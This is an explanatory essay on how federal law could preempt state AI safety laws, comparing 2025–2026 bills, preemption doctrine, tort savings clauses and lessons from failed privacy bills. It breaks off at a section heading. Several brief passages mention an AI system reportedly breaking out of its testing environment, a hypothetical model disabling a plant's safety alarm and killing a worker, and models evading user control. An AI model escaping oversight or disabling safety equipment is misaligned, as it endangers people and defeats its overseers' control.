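# Designing federal preemption of state AI laws: floors, ceilings, savings clauses and waivers

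## How federal law displaces state law, and what the AI bills propose

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In the United States, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can regulate the companies that build artificial intelligence. Several states have done so since 2024, while Congress has passed no general AI statute. Members of Congress and the White House have made several proposals that would decide how much of this state law stays in force. The 2026 bills differ more over whether states may impose further requirements on the largest AI developers than over what those developers should have to do.

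### The Supremacy Clause and its three kinds of implied conflict

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them whatever state law provides. The clause gives Congress no new powers, so Congress must already have authority over the subject, which for AI comes mainly from its power over interstate commerce. A valid federal statute overrides state law that conflicts with it, and most of the litigation is about whether a conflict exists.

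Express preemption occurs when the text of a federal statute explicitly displaces state law. A court then has to decide how much state law the text displaces. Implied preemption, which a court infers without such text, takes three forms.

Field preemption applies where Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left the states no room to regulate it. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for immigrants who failed to carry federal registration papers. Federal law already imposed the same duty, but states may not regulate in a field Congress has occupied, even with rules that match federal law.

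Impossibility preemption is a narrow ground that applies where nobody could obey both federal and state law. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), California kept out avocados with less than 8 percent oil, while federal rules let Florida growers judge ripeness by picking date, size and weight. The Court found no preemption because the growers could satisfy both laws by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

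Obstacle preemption applies where a person could obey both laws but the state law would frustrate what Congress set out to do. The test comes from *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), in which the Court set aside Pennsylvania's registration scheme for foreigners because it interfered with a single national scheme. This is the hardest of the three forms to predict, since judges have to infer a purpose that Congress may never have stated. Courts could therefore still find that a federal AI law displaced state laws even if it had no preemption clause.

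All of these depend on an act of Congress. A president cannot displace state law by order alone, and a federal agency can do so only within the powers Congress has given it, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, takes the same position. It has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

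### Floor, ceiling and moratorium

A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed, and a ceiling bars states from going beyond the federal rule. A moratorium bans state regulation for a set time, whether or not a federal rule replaces it.

Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident and a state gives them 72 hours. If the federal rule is a floor, both deadlines are law, and a developer has to meet the state's 72 hours. If it is a ceiling, the state cannot punish a developer for taking the full 15 days. If the federal rule comes with a moratorium on state rules, the deadline is 15 days until the moratorium expires, and the state can then enforce its 72 hours again. If there is a moratorium but no federal rule, the developer has no deadline until the moratorium expires. If Congress sets 15 days and writes nothing about state law, the avocado case suggests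 that the 72 hours would stand, because a report within 72 hours satisfies both laws. The developer would have to argue obstacle preemption, for instance that Congress chose 15 days so that companies would investigate before they reported.

The state numbers come from real statutes, but the federal one is invented. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main House bill of that year, would also give developers 72 hours, starting when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk. For incident reporting, the choice between a federal floor and a ceiling would therefore change little at first. It would start to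 matter if New York, or any other state, wanted to require reports within 24 hours for every incident.

A moratorium without a federal rule also raises a constitutional doubt that the other two designs mostly avoid. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order states to refrain from legislating. A preemption clause must regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a federal right to operate subject only to federal constraints. Such a moratorium meets this requirement less clearly than a ceiling does, though its defenders could argue that freedom from state rules is itself such a right.

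### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois passed a third frontier law, SB 315, in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three together as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's broader 2024 AI Act in 2026, governs automated tools that influence decisions about people in areas such as jobs and loans.

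The first three laws resemble one another and the duties in the federal bills. If Congress displaced SB 53, developers would owe much the same duties to the federal government instead. The federal bills have no counterpart to AB 2013 or SB 189, so displacing SB 189 would remove its duties without replacing them.

### From a bare moratorium to a floor

The House passed the first proposal, a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. According to the legal research group LawAI, the ban would have set aside every state AI law that was not generally applicable and replaced them with "essentially nothing". Senators tried tying it to broadband money and then cutting it to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to attach it to (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers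 try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed again.

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened some states' broadband funds, and asked his advisers for a legislative recommendation. The order itself displaced no state law, for the reason EPIC gives. The recommendation, which came in March 2026, asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and to keep states from regulating AI development. It also opposed any new federal AI regulator.

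The House bills of mid-2026 broke with this pattern by offering something in exchange. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The ban on state laws would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office confirmed to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft would also preempt California's training-data law. The same article reported opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups.

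Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on the most advanced models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They narrowed the preemption to catastrophic risk and dropped its expiry date. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Senate negotiators had their own draft in September. On 19 November Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act and three other House members outlined a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act.

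| Proposal | What it displaces | Direction | Federal duties in its place | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025; the Senate struck it out 99–1 on 1 July 2025 | State laws that regulate AI, except generally applicable ones | Moratorium | None | Ten years; five in a late compromise |
| Executive order, 11 December 2025 | Nothing directly; it relies on lawsuits and funding pressure | Against state AI laws | None | None |
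| White House recommendation, March 2026 | State rules on AI development, and others that burden AI unduly | Ceiling | Light national standard, no new regulator | None proposed |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | State laws on the development of models | Moratorium with a federal rule | Safety frameworks, audits every six months, whistleblower protection | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 2026 | State duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Ceiling | Safety frameworks, audits, 72-hour incident reports, emergency orders | None |
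| Revised FRONTIER Act, 19 November 2026 | No stricter state law | Floor | An updated version of the July duties | Depends on the bill text |
| SAFE AI Act, outline, 19 November 2026 | No stricter state law | Floor | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties, emergency powers | None announced |

The July bill is the most detailed ceiling. Its duties increase with a developer's size. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents. Those that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Developers with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to retain a federally licensed verifier to judge,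 at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. States would lose the power to write rules in this area, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and could sue to enforce the federal duties.

Under section 9, the preemption clause, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas the bill covers. The bill never defines "new", so California could argue that an obligation in force since January 2026 is not new and that the ban covers only later laws. The word "enforce" weakens this argument, since a state barred from adopting later laws would hardly have any to enforce. The sponsors' intention weakens it further. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the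 clause. "New" may only have meant "additional to the federal duties". On balance, the July bill did not spare the existing laws, but a judge who gave more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary could decide otherwise.

Trahan's November revision reversed section 9, making the federal duties a minimum that states could exceed. She could do this without rebuilding the bill because none of the duties on developers depends on section 9. A company can file a 72-hour report with the Commerce Department whether or not New York also requires one. She released a summary, and her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised the full bill text later. The wording will matter because a clause that saves stricter state laws only from express preemption would still let a developer argue that a state rule is an obstacle to the federal scheme. Other parts of the July bill also displace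 state law, such as the immunity from state lawsuits that section 5 gives to licensed verifiers, and a new section 9 would not by itself undo them.

Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, wanted to leave room for her state's safeguards, so support for a floor does not follow party lines neatly. The sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

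Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Bills the current Congress has not passed, including H.R. 9925, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress less likely to support ceilings. President Trump, who since 2025 has wanted state AI laws overridden, will still be able to veto bills.

### The case for one rule and the case for letting states go further

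The simplest argument for a ceiling is that a developer would have one set of rules to follow. The July bill's sponsors made this argument repeatedly when they announced the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat, who wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Trahan, who changed course four months later, praised "a single, clear national standard".

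How much this matters depends on the duty. Filing three incident reports with three governments costs a company with billions in revenue very little. California's SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard in place of its own. The burden becomes serious when states give conflicting instructions about the model itself, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily train another for Illinois. None of the three frontier laws goes that far yet, though a supporter of ceilings would reply that Congress should act before one does.

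Interstate effects are a better argument for preemption, and I think the best one a small state's governor would make. One state's rules for a nationwide product also affect people in other states. If California requires a safeguard, people in Ohio get it too, along with any delay or expense, even though they can't vote in California.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) observes that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 have consequences across the United States and abroad, and gives this as a reason for the state to choose well. Opponents of state regulation can use the same fact to argue that Congress should make those choices instead.

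Supporters of a ceiling also point out that the federal government has the intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, compared with about $15 million now, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Federal capacity is a reason to have a federal rule, but a floor is also a federal rule, so this capacity supports a ceiling only if state regulators would get in the way of the federal ones.

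Unlike a floor, a ceiling can win votes for a federal bill. LawAI describes the June draft as a trade in which Obernolte accepted real duties for developers and Trahan accepted preemption. The group opposed that draft but thought a similar bill, with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, would be "an excellent first step". A supporter of strict regulation might reasonably accept a ceiling if the alternative is no federal law.

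The first argument for a floor is timing. California, New York and Illinois all legislated before Congress did, and a ceiling would replace existing laws with an agency that has yet to be organized. Section 9 of the July bill, for example, has no delayed start, so its ban on state rules would apply from the day of enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. The largest would have a year from the licensing of the first suitable verifier to retain one. In the meantime, if section 9 covers SB 53, California could not enforce its own framework requirement. Litigation could prolong the gap. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, called it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal replacement "might not survive review". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but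 Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the July bill as an advance on the June draft but singled out its preemption of state safeguards as controversial.

A federal agency can also meet its deadlines but set weak rules or fall behind the technology. In the week the FRONTIER Act appeared, one of its sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. The bill gives the Commerce Department some room to respond, since officials must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. But they could only raise, not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law. If a cheaper model turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover its developer, and under a ceiling no state could impose transparency, audit or reporting duties on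 that developer in the meantime.

The legal scholar William Buzbee stated this worry in general terms in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), arguing that mistakes in a federal floor are easier to correct than mistakes in a ceiling. When a floor is too low, state legislatures, state agencies and courts hearing injury claims can all add protection. A ceiling, which he preferred to call a "unitary federal choice", leaves the decision to one institution, so if lobbying, poor information or neglect leads to a bad decision, no other institution may correct it.

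Buzbee's asymmetry applies only when the federal rule is too lax. A floor doesn't let states relax a federal rule that is too strict, and it doesn't stop a state from overreaching. The choice therefore depends on whether one worries more that Congress will underregulate AI, which favors a floor, or that a single state will overregulate it, which favors a ceiling. The record so far supports the first concern, since Congress has enacted nothing and the three frontier laws mostly require disclosure.

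A floor also needs a way to tell which of two rules is stricter. That is easy for deadlines, because 72 hours is shorter than 15 days, but harder for audits. If Illinois required auditors to check whether a developer had kept its own promises, and the federal verifier checked whether those promises were adequate, neither rule would be clearly stricter. The developer could probably comply with both, at extra cost, and would have to persuade a court that the state rule was an obstacle to the federal law before ignoring the state rule.

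## Which state laws are displaced and which are saved: general law, deployment rules and tort suits

A ceiling displaces only the state laws that its wording covers. A typical preemption clause has a trigger, the words that link state law to the subject states may not regulate, followed by a list of exceptions. Small changes in the wording of either can determine whether a state keeps its chatbot law, or whether the family of someone killed by an AI system can sue.

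### Trigger words and how courts apply them

"Relating to" is the broadest phrase commonly used in preemption clauses. It covers any state law that has a "connection with" the subject or makes "reference to" it, and courts have struggled to find its limits. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in 1997 that "everything is related to everything else". If Congress displaced every state law relating to AI, a company that screened job applicants with AI software could argue that it no longer had to obey the state's discrimination law.

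The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal statute on commercial email, is much narrower. It displaces state laws that "expressly regulate" the use of email to send commercial messages. A court therefore applies a facial test, looking at what the text of the state law regulates. A trespass law that also applies to spammers survives because it isn't about email.

The June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) falls somewhere between the two. Section 121 would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) contains the most detailed analysis of the clause, says no existing preemption statute uses "specifically regulating". He expects courts to apply a functional test, judging a state law by what it makes companies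 do, regardless of the subject it names.

His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California required slaughterhouses to put down animals that could not walk and banned the sale of their meat. Federal law allowed slaughterhouses to process such pigs after inspection, and it barred states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouse operations. California argued that its ban regulated sales, not operations. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a slaughterhouse could obey the ban only by changing how it handled the pigs. The ban therefore "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way.

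A state could do the same with AI by banning the sale of any chatbot whose underlying model had not gone through a particular evaluation during training. The ban would count as a rule about sales under a facial test, but under a functional test it would count as an instruction to developers about training, and the June draft would displace it.

### How much the June draft would displace

Bullock argues that the draft would probably displace any law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models, even if the law is addressed to deployers. He thinks it would almost certainly reach California's AB 2013, Colorado's SB 189, some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions, and Texas's TRAIGA, which, among other things, prohibits developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about child-safety laws for chatbots, such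 as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These regulate "operators", but an operator might have to retrain or fine-tune a model to comply.

The sponsors gave a narrower account of what the draft would displace. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, named the three frontier laws, AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. The document's list of laws that would survive included product liability, civil rights, workplace, copyright and consumer privacy laws, and laws on child sexual abuse material. The draft's findings slightly support this reading, because they describe its purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper also expected laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive.

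Bullock's argument is strong for AB 2013, since Trahan's office agrees with him. He is probably right about part of TRAIGA too, although the Texas law also covers distributing the prohibited systems, and the draft would leave distribution to the states. His argument is weaker for chatbots. The draft exempts any state law "applicable to activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, and the meat statute had no comparable exception for sales. Idaho could argue that running a chatbot for children is such an activity.

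SB 942 poses a separate problem for the sponsors' account. A watermark goes into content that a system generates after its release, so the deployment exception might seem to save the whole law. But if part of SB 942 counts as regulating development, presumably because developers build in the watermarking before release, a chatbot law that requires retraining might count too. The sponsors could have avoided most of this uncertainty by listing the laws or duties they meant to displace.

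Bullock recommends roughly this. He would have Congress preempt issue by issue, displacing state audit rules, for instance, only where it creates federal audits. He thought this one-to-one exchange would be "a very reasonable compromise" and would win over many of the draft's opponents. His reasoning is partly political, since child-safety laws have powerful supporters, who would gain nothing from a bill about catastrophic risk. The draft did not mention protections for children. Obernolte's office told The Daily Signal that he wanted to handle them in separate legislation (*Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

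Bullock's other reason to avoid broad preemption is that nobody knows which state laws AI will make necessary. He worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029 than about losing existing ones. A supporter of broad preemption could answer that, under a narrow clause, Congress would have to legislate again on every new issue and states would act faster than it could. That is a real drawback, but Congress has not passed one general AI statute, and it seems as unlikely to repair an overbroad clause as to extend a narrow one.

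### What the carve-outs save

The FRONTIER Act comes close to the issue-by-issue approach. Section 9 of the July bill would preempt state laws only on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting that concern catastrophic risk. AB 2013 would probably survive because it requires a summary of training data, written mainly for copyright owners and consumers, that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

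Section 8 of the December 2025 executive order also lists exceptions, but they only limit which state AI laws the president's advisers should propose to preempt in their legislative recommendation.

| Kind of state law | June draft, section 121 | FRONTIER Act, section 9 (July) | Executive order, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally applicable law | Saved | Saved if it does not target AI developers | Not listed |
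| Use and deployment | Saved for anything at or after deployment | Saved for deployers and users, if it puts no duties on developers over training or release | Not listed |
| Protection of minors | Not listed | Saved, including age checks and parental controls | Saved |
| State procurement and use of AI | Not listed | Saved | Saved |
| Common-law remedies | Saved | Not listed | Not listed |
| Data centers | Not listed | Not listed | Saved, apart from general permitting reforms |

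How much state law a bill preserves depends on what it preempts, not just on how many exceptions it lists. The July bill has an exception for minors that the June draft lacks, but a chatbot law for children would rarely need it, because such a law seldom concerns catastrophic risk and so would fall outside section 9. The June draft preempts a much wider range of state laws, so its exceptions matter far more.

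Preempting narrow subjects can also produce odd results. Section 9 would stop a state from making a developer publish its tests for catastrophic risk or get a certificate before release, since certification counts as outside verification. Read literally, it would still let the state ban the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass death, because a ban involves no disclosure, audit or report. That ban would be harsher than either of the other laws, though a developer would surely argue that it was an obstacle to the federal scheme.

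### Where development ends and deployment begins

Most of these proposals assume that a state can regulate how people use a model without regulating how a company makes it. Suppose a state requires chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line. One operator adds a filter that detects such messages, which is plainly a deployment measure. Another finds that filters miss too many cases and fine-tunes the model, which the June draft defines as development. Under Bullock's test, the law would be safe from preemption as long as filters worked well enough, but vulnerable once operators could comply only by retraining the model. A judge would therefore have to decide whether filters were adequate, and the answer could change with the next generation of models.

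The June draft defines development as what a developer does to a model "prior to its deployment", but companies keep changing models after they release them, so timing doesn't separate development from deployment. If a company fine-tunes a chatbot that is already in use, its work comes after the old version's deployment and before the new one's. Anyone who fine-tunes another company's model also becomes the developer of the result. A hospital that adapts a purchased model to its own records could therefore claim protection that Congress designed for AI laboratories.

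The July bill defines developers by what they do, so timing matters less. Its deployment exception covers rules for "deployers or users", but a company counts as a developer unless it is solely a deployer. The largest AI companies both train models and offer them to the public, so they would count as developers even when a state was regulating their consumer products. This does little harm when the preemption trigger is limited to catastrophic risk. With the June draft's trigger, though, the same definition could prevent states from applying most chatbot rules to the biggest companies.

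### Whether the preempting words cover tort suits

Someone injured by a product can bring a tort suit, which is a claim for damages over a wrong such as negligence. Most state tort law is common law, which judges have built up case by case, rather than statute. A verdict against a developer can change its behavior as effectively as a regulation. Courts therefore have to decide whether words like "law" and "requirement" in a preemption clause include tort duties.

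In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a propeller guard. The Federal Boat Safety Act barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set a different safety standard, but its savings clause preserved liability at common law. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed. It read "a law or regulation" to mean only statutes and regulations, because a "law" broad enough to include the common law would have made "regulation" redundant. The savings clause supported that reading. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it, but the Court held that this decision did not by itself bar states from requiring them.

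*Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014) reached the opposite result. Northwest Airlines removed a member from its frequent-flyer program, saying he had abused it, and he sued for breach of the duty of good faith that state law adds to contracts. The Airline Deregulation Act displaces any "law, regulation, or other provision having the force and effect of law" related to an airline's prices, routes or services. The Court unanimously held that this phrase covers common-law rules, and his claim failed because he was using the duty to enlarge what the airline had agreed to. Although this was a contract case, the Court's reading of the phrase applies equally to torts.

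The two AI bills differ in the same way. The June draft covers "any law or regulation" and saves common-law remedies, much as the boat statute did. The FRONTIER Act covers "any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" and does not mention the common law. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the Supreme Court confirmed that "requirements" include tort duties, a point both sides had accepted.

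John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly found that Roundup's active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer, approved the label without a warning, and required Monsanto to use that label. On 25 June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against Durnell, holding that the EPA's approval of this particular label was itself a federal requirement.

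Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the statute already required adequate warnings, so Missouri was enforcing that duty rather than adding to it. The majority thought this comparison was far too general because the agency had decided what warning was adequate for Roundup.

For AI, *Durnell* means that a federal official's decision about one product can defeat a lawsuit even if Congress never wrote a rule on the point. A passed audit is a weaker basis for preemption than Monsanto's label was, because Monsanto could not lawfully add the warning the jury wanted, while a developer whose safeguards satisfy a federal verifier can still add more. The ruling also concerned only warnings. The jury had rejected Durnell's claims of defective design and negligence, as Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn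 Claims* explains, so the justices did not have to consider them.

Six weeks earlier the Court had ruled for an injured man in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his vehicle at the side of an Illinois road. He sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that arranged the shipment, for hiring a trucking company with a poor federal safety rating. Federal law displaces state laws related to brokers' prices, routes and services, but it preserves a state's "safety regulatory authority" with respect to motor vehicles. All nine justices held that this exception saved the suit, because common-law duties are part of how a state regulates safety and a claim about choosing a safe trucking company concerns the trucks that company will drive.

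*Montgomery* helps people who want to sue AI developers, because it shows that an exception for a state's regulatory authority can save tort suits without mentioning them. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act preserves state authority to enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence law fits that description. The ruling could also help developers. The Court widened the trucking statute's exception by reading "with respect to" broadly, as meaning "concerning". Section 9 displaces obligations "with respect to" its three subjects, so the same reading would widen the bill's preemption.

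In a concurrence, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the case close and gave weight to the lack of meaningful federal safety rules for how brokers choose carriers. He doubted that Congress had meant to leave brokers in a "black hole" without such regulation. That argument would carry less weight against a large AI developer under the FRONTIER Act, because the developer could point to federal audits.

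### When a savings clause fails to save a suit

A suit that gets past the express preemption clause can still fail through implied preemption, even if Congress wrote a savings clause. Alexis Geier was hurt in a 1992 crash and sued Honda because her 1987 Accord had no airbag. The federal vehicle safety statute provided that compliance with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court agreed that this savings clause kept her suit outside the statute's express preemption, but held by five votes to four that the suit was impliedly preempted.

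The majority found that her claim was an obstacle to the Department of Transportation's goals. The department had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices, and had phased them in. It wanted a mix of devices on the road so that it could compare them, lower costs and win public acceptance. A state-law duty to install airbags immediately would have defeated that plan.

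*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) involved the same savings clause and a later version of the same safety standard. Thanh Williamson died in a collision while wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a Mazda minivan. The standard let carmakers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat, and Mazda argued that a jury could not take away that choice. The Court unanimously disagreed. It found that the department had left the choice open mainly because it thought requiring shoulder belts in those seats would cost too much, not because it wanted a variety of belts. A regulator's decision not to require something because of its cost does not by itself stop states from requiring it through tort law.

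Federal rules gave both carmakers a choice, but the cases differed in why the regulator had allowed it. The Court inferred the reasons largely from the Transportation Department's explanations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would write the requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Developers would have a *Geier* defense if the department explained that it wanted companies to try different safeguards so that everyone could learn which worked best. But injured people could rely on *Williamson* if it merely called its rules a minimum, the word the bill uses.

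### A death after a passed audit

Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI model to run its equipment. The model switches off a working alarm and an employee dies. Her family sues the developer for negligent design, arguing that it should have trained the model to get a person's approval before disabling safety equipment. The developer has passed its federal audit, and the verifier has examined this design choice and judged it adequate.

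If Congress had barred states from enforcing "any law, regulation, or other requirement" on the design of AI models and included no savings clause, the family would probably lose at the outset. After *Ginsberg* and *Durnell*, a court would very likely treat the duty of care as a requirement. The suit would be blocked even if the developer had failed its audit. Federal officials could fine the developer for failing, but the fine would not compensate the family.

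If Congress added that nothing in the section alters remedies under the common law, the suit would survive the express clause. The developer could then cite *Geier* and argue that verifiers under the FRONTIER Act already judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a jury should not strike that balance again. The family would answer that a risk is catastrophic under the bill only if it threatens more than fifty people or more than $1 billion in damage, so Congress had set no policy on accidents that kill one person. The family has the better argument but could spend years in court establishing it. The June draft's savings clause would not prevent that litigation, because it applies only to preemption by "this section" and the audit rules are in a different section.

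Suppose Congress also provided that compliance is no defense to a state lawsuit and that no court may find implied preemption. The compliance provision would do little alone. A similar one did not save the suit in *Geier*, and in *Durnell* the Court read a provision that registration was no defense to "any offense under this subchapter" as covering only federal enforcement. The family could take its case to a jury mainly because of the ban on implied preemption. It would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the death, and the developer could use the audit as evidence of reasonable care. Congress might sensibly keep an exception for impossibility, so that no developer paid damages for a design that federal law had required.

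The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July doesn't match any of these versions. A claim of negligent design would probably survive section 9, because it isn't about disclosure, audits or incident reports, but the bill doesn't rule out implied preemption. A claim that the developer failed to warn of a catastrophic risk would be more likely to be preempted, since a warning is a disclosure.

The family might also want to sue the verifier that approved the safeguards. The bill gives licensed verifiers immunity from claims over "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. One death at a chemical plant probably doesn't meet the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk, so the immunity might not apply and the family could sue for ordinary negligence. Sixty deaths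 from the same mistake might not meet it either, because the definition also requires the model to have done one of several listed things, such as helping someone release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading its user's control. If a model had evaded the plant's control and killed sixty people, their families could almost certainly sue the verifier only for willful misconduct.

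## What the failed privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 show about preemption

Congress argued over floors, ceilings and lawsuits in consumer privacy for years before AI laws raised the same questions. It has mostly left state privacy law in place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025). HIPAA, the health privacy statute, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers banks and other financial firms, set floors. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is an exception because it displaces some state rules on credit data.

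Two bipartisan bills would have set a ceiling instead. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) got through committee in 2022, and a committee session on the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) was called off minutes before it was due to start in 2024. The full House voted on neither. Preemption, which people often blame for both failures, explains the House's inaction in 2022 fairly well, but it doesn't account for the Senate's role, and it is a poor explanation of what happened in 2024.

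### A ceiling with nineteen exceptions

The ADPPA would have limited the personal data that companies could collect and given people rights to see, correct and delete it. Section 404 would have barred states from keeping any law "covered by the provisions of this Act" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, 2022).

"Covered by" is probably narrower than "relating to". In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a widow sued a railroad after a train killed her husband at a crossing. The railroad safety statute displaced state law once federal officials issued a rule "covering" the same subject. The Supreme Court held that a federal rule covers a subject only if it largely takes over that subject, rather than merely touching on it. Federal speed limits therefore defeated her claim that the train was going too fast, but her claim about inadequate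 warning devices survived.

The committee followed this general rule with nineteen lettered exceptions. Most save a category of state law, such as civil rights law, contract and tort law, data-breach notices, wiretapping, facial recognition, medical records, or the privacy of employees and students. Two name particular statutes. One saves Illinois's genetic privacy act and its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. The other saves the section of California's privacy law that lets victims of data breaches sue.

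Naming a state law in the bill settles without litigation whether it survives, but it favors the states whose laws the drafters had in mind. The bill didn't name Texas's biometric privacy statute. Texas could have relied on the exception for facial recognition, but that exception doesn't obviously cover fingerprints. The drafters also had to decide whether to save a law as it stood or as the state might later amend it. They saved the California section "as amended on November 3, 2020" but put no date on the Illinois acts, so Illinois could arguably have amended those acts without losing the protection.

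Categories adapt better to new laws, but a loosely worded one can undo the general rule of preemption. Section 404(c) separately saved "any statute creating a remedy for civil relief". Read literally, that would have spared any state privacy law that let people sue, including laws the committee plainly meant to displace. A court would probably have read it more narrowly, but companies and states would have had to litigate the question.

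One clause let the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, enforce the federal act in the same way it enforced state law, but did not let it write stricter rules. MLex's *Despite historic milestone, US privacy legislation may need tweaks to become law* called this a compromise "in name only", because the agency probably already had those enforcement powers under the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022) reported doubts that Congress could give a state agency such a power. The clause used the word "may", so it at least did not order a state to do anything.

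### Lawsuits in exchange for preemption

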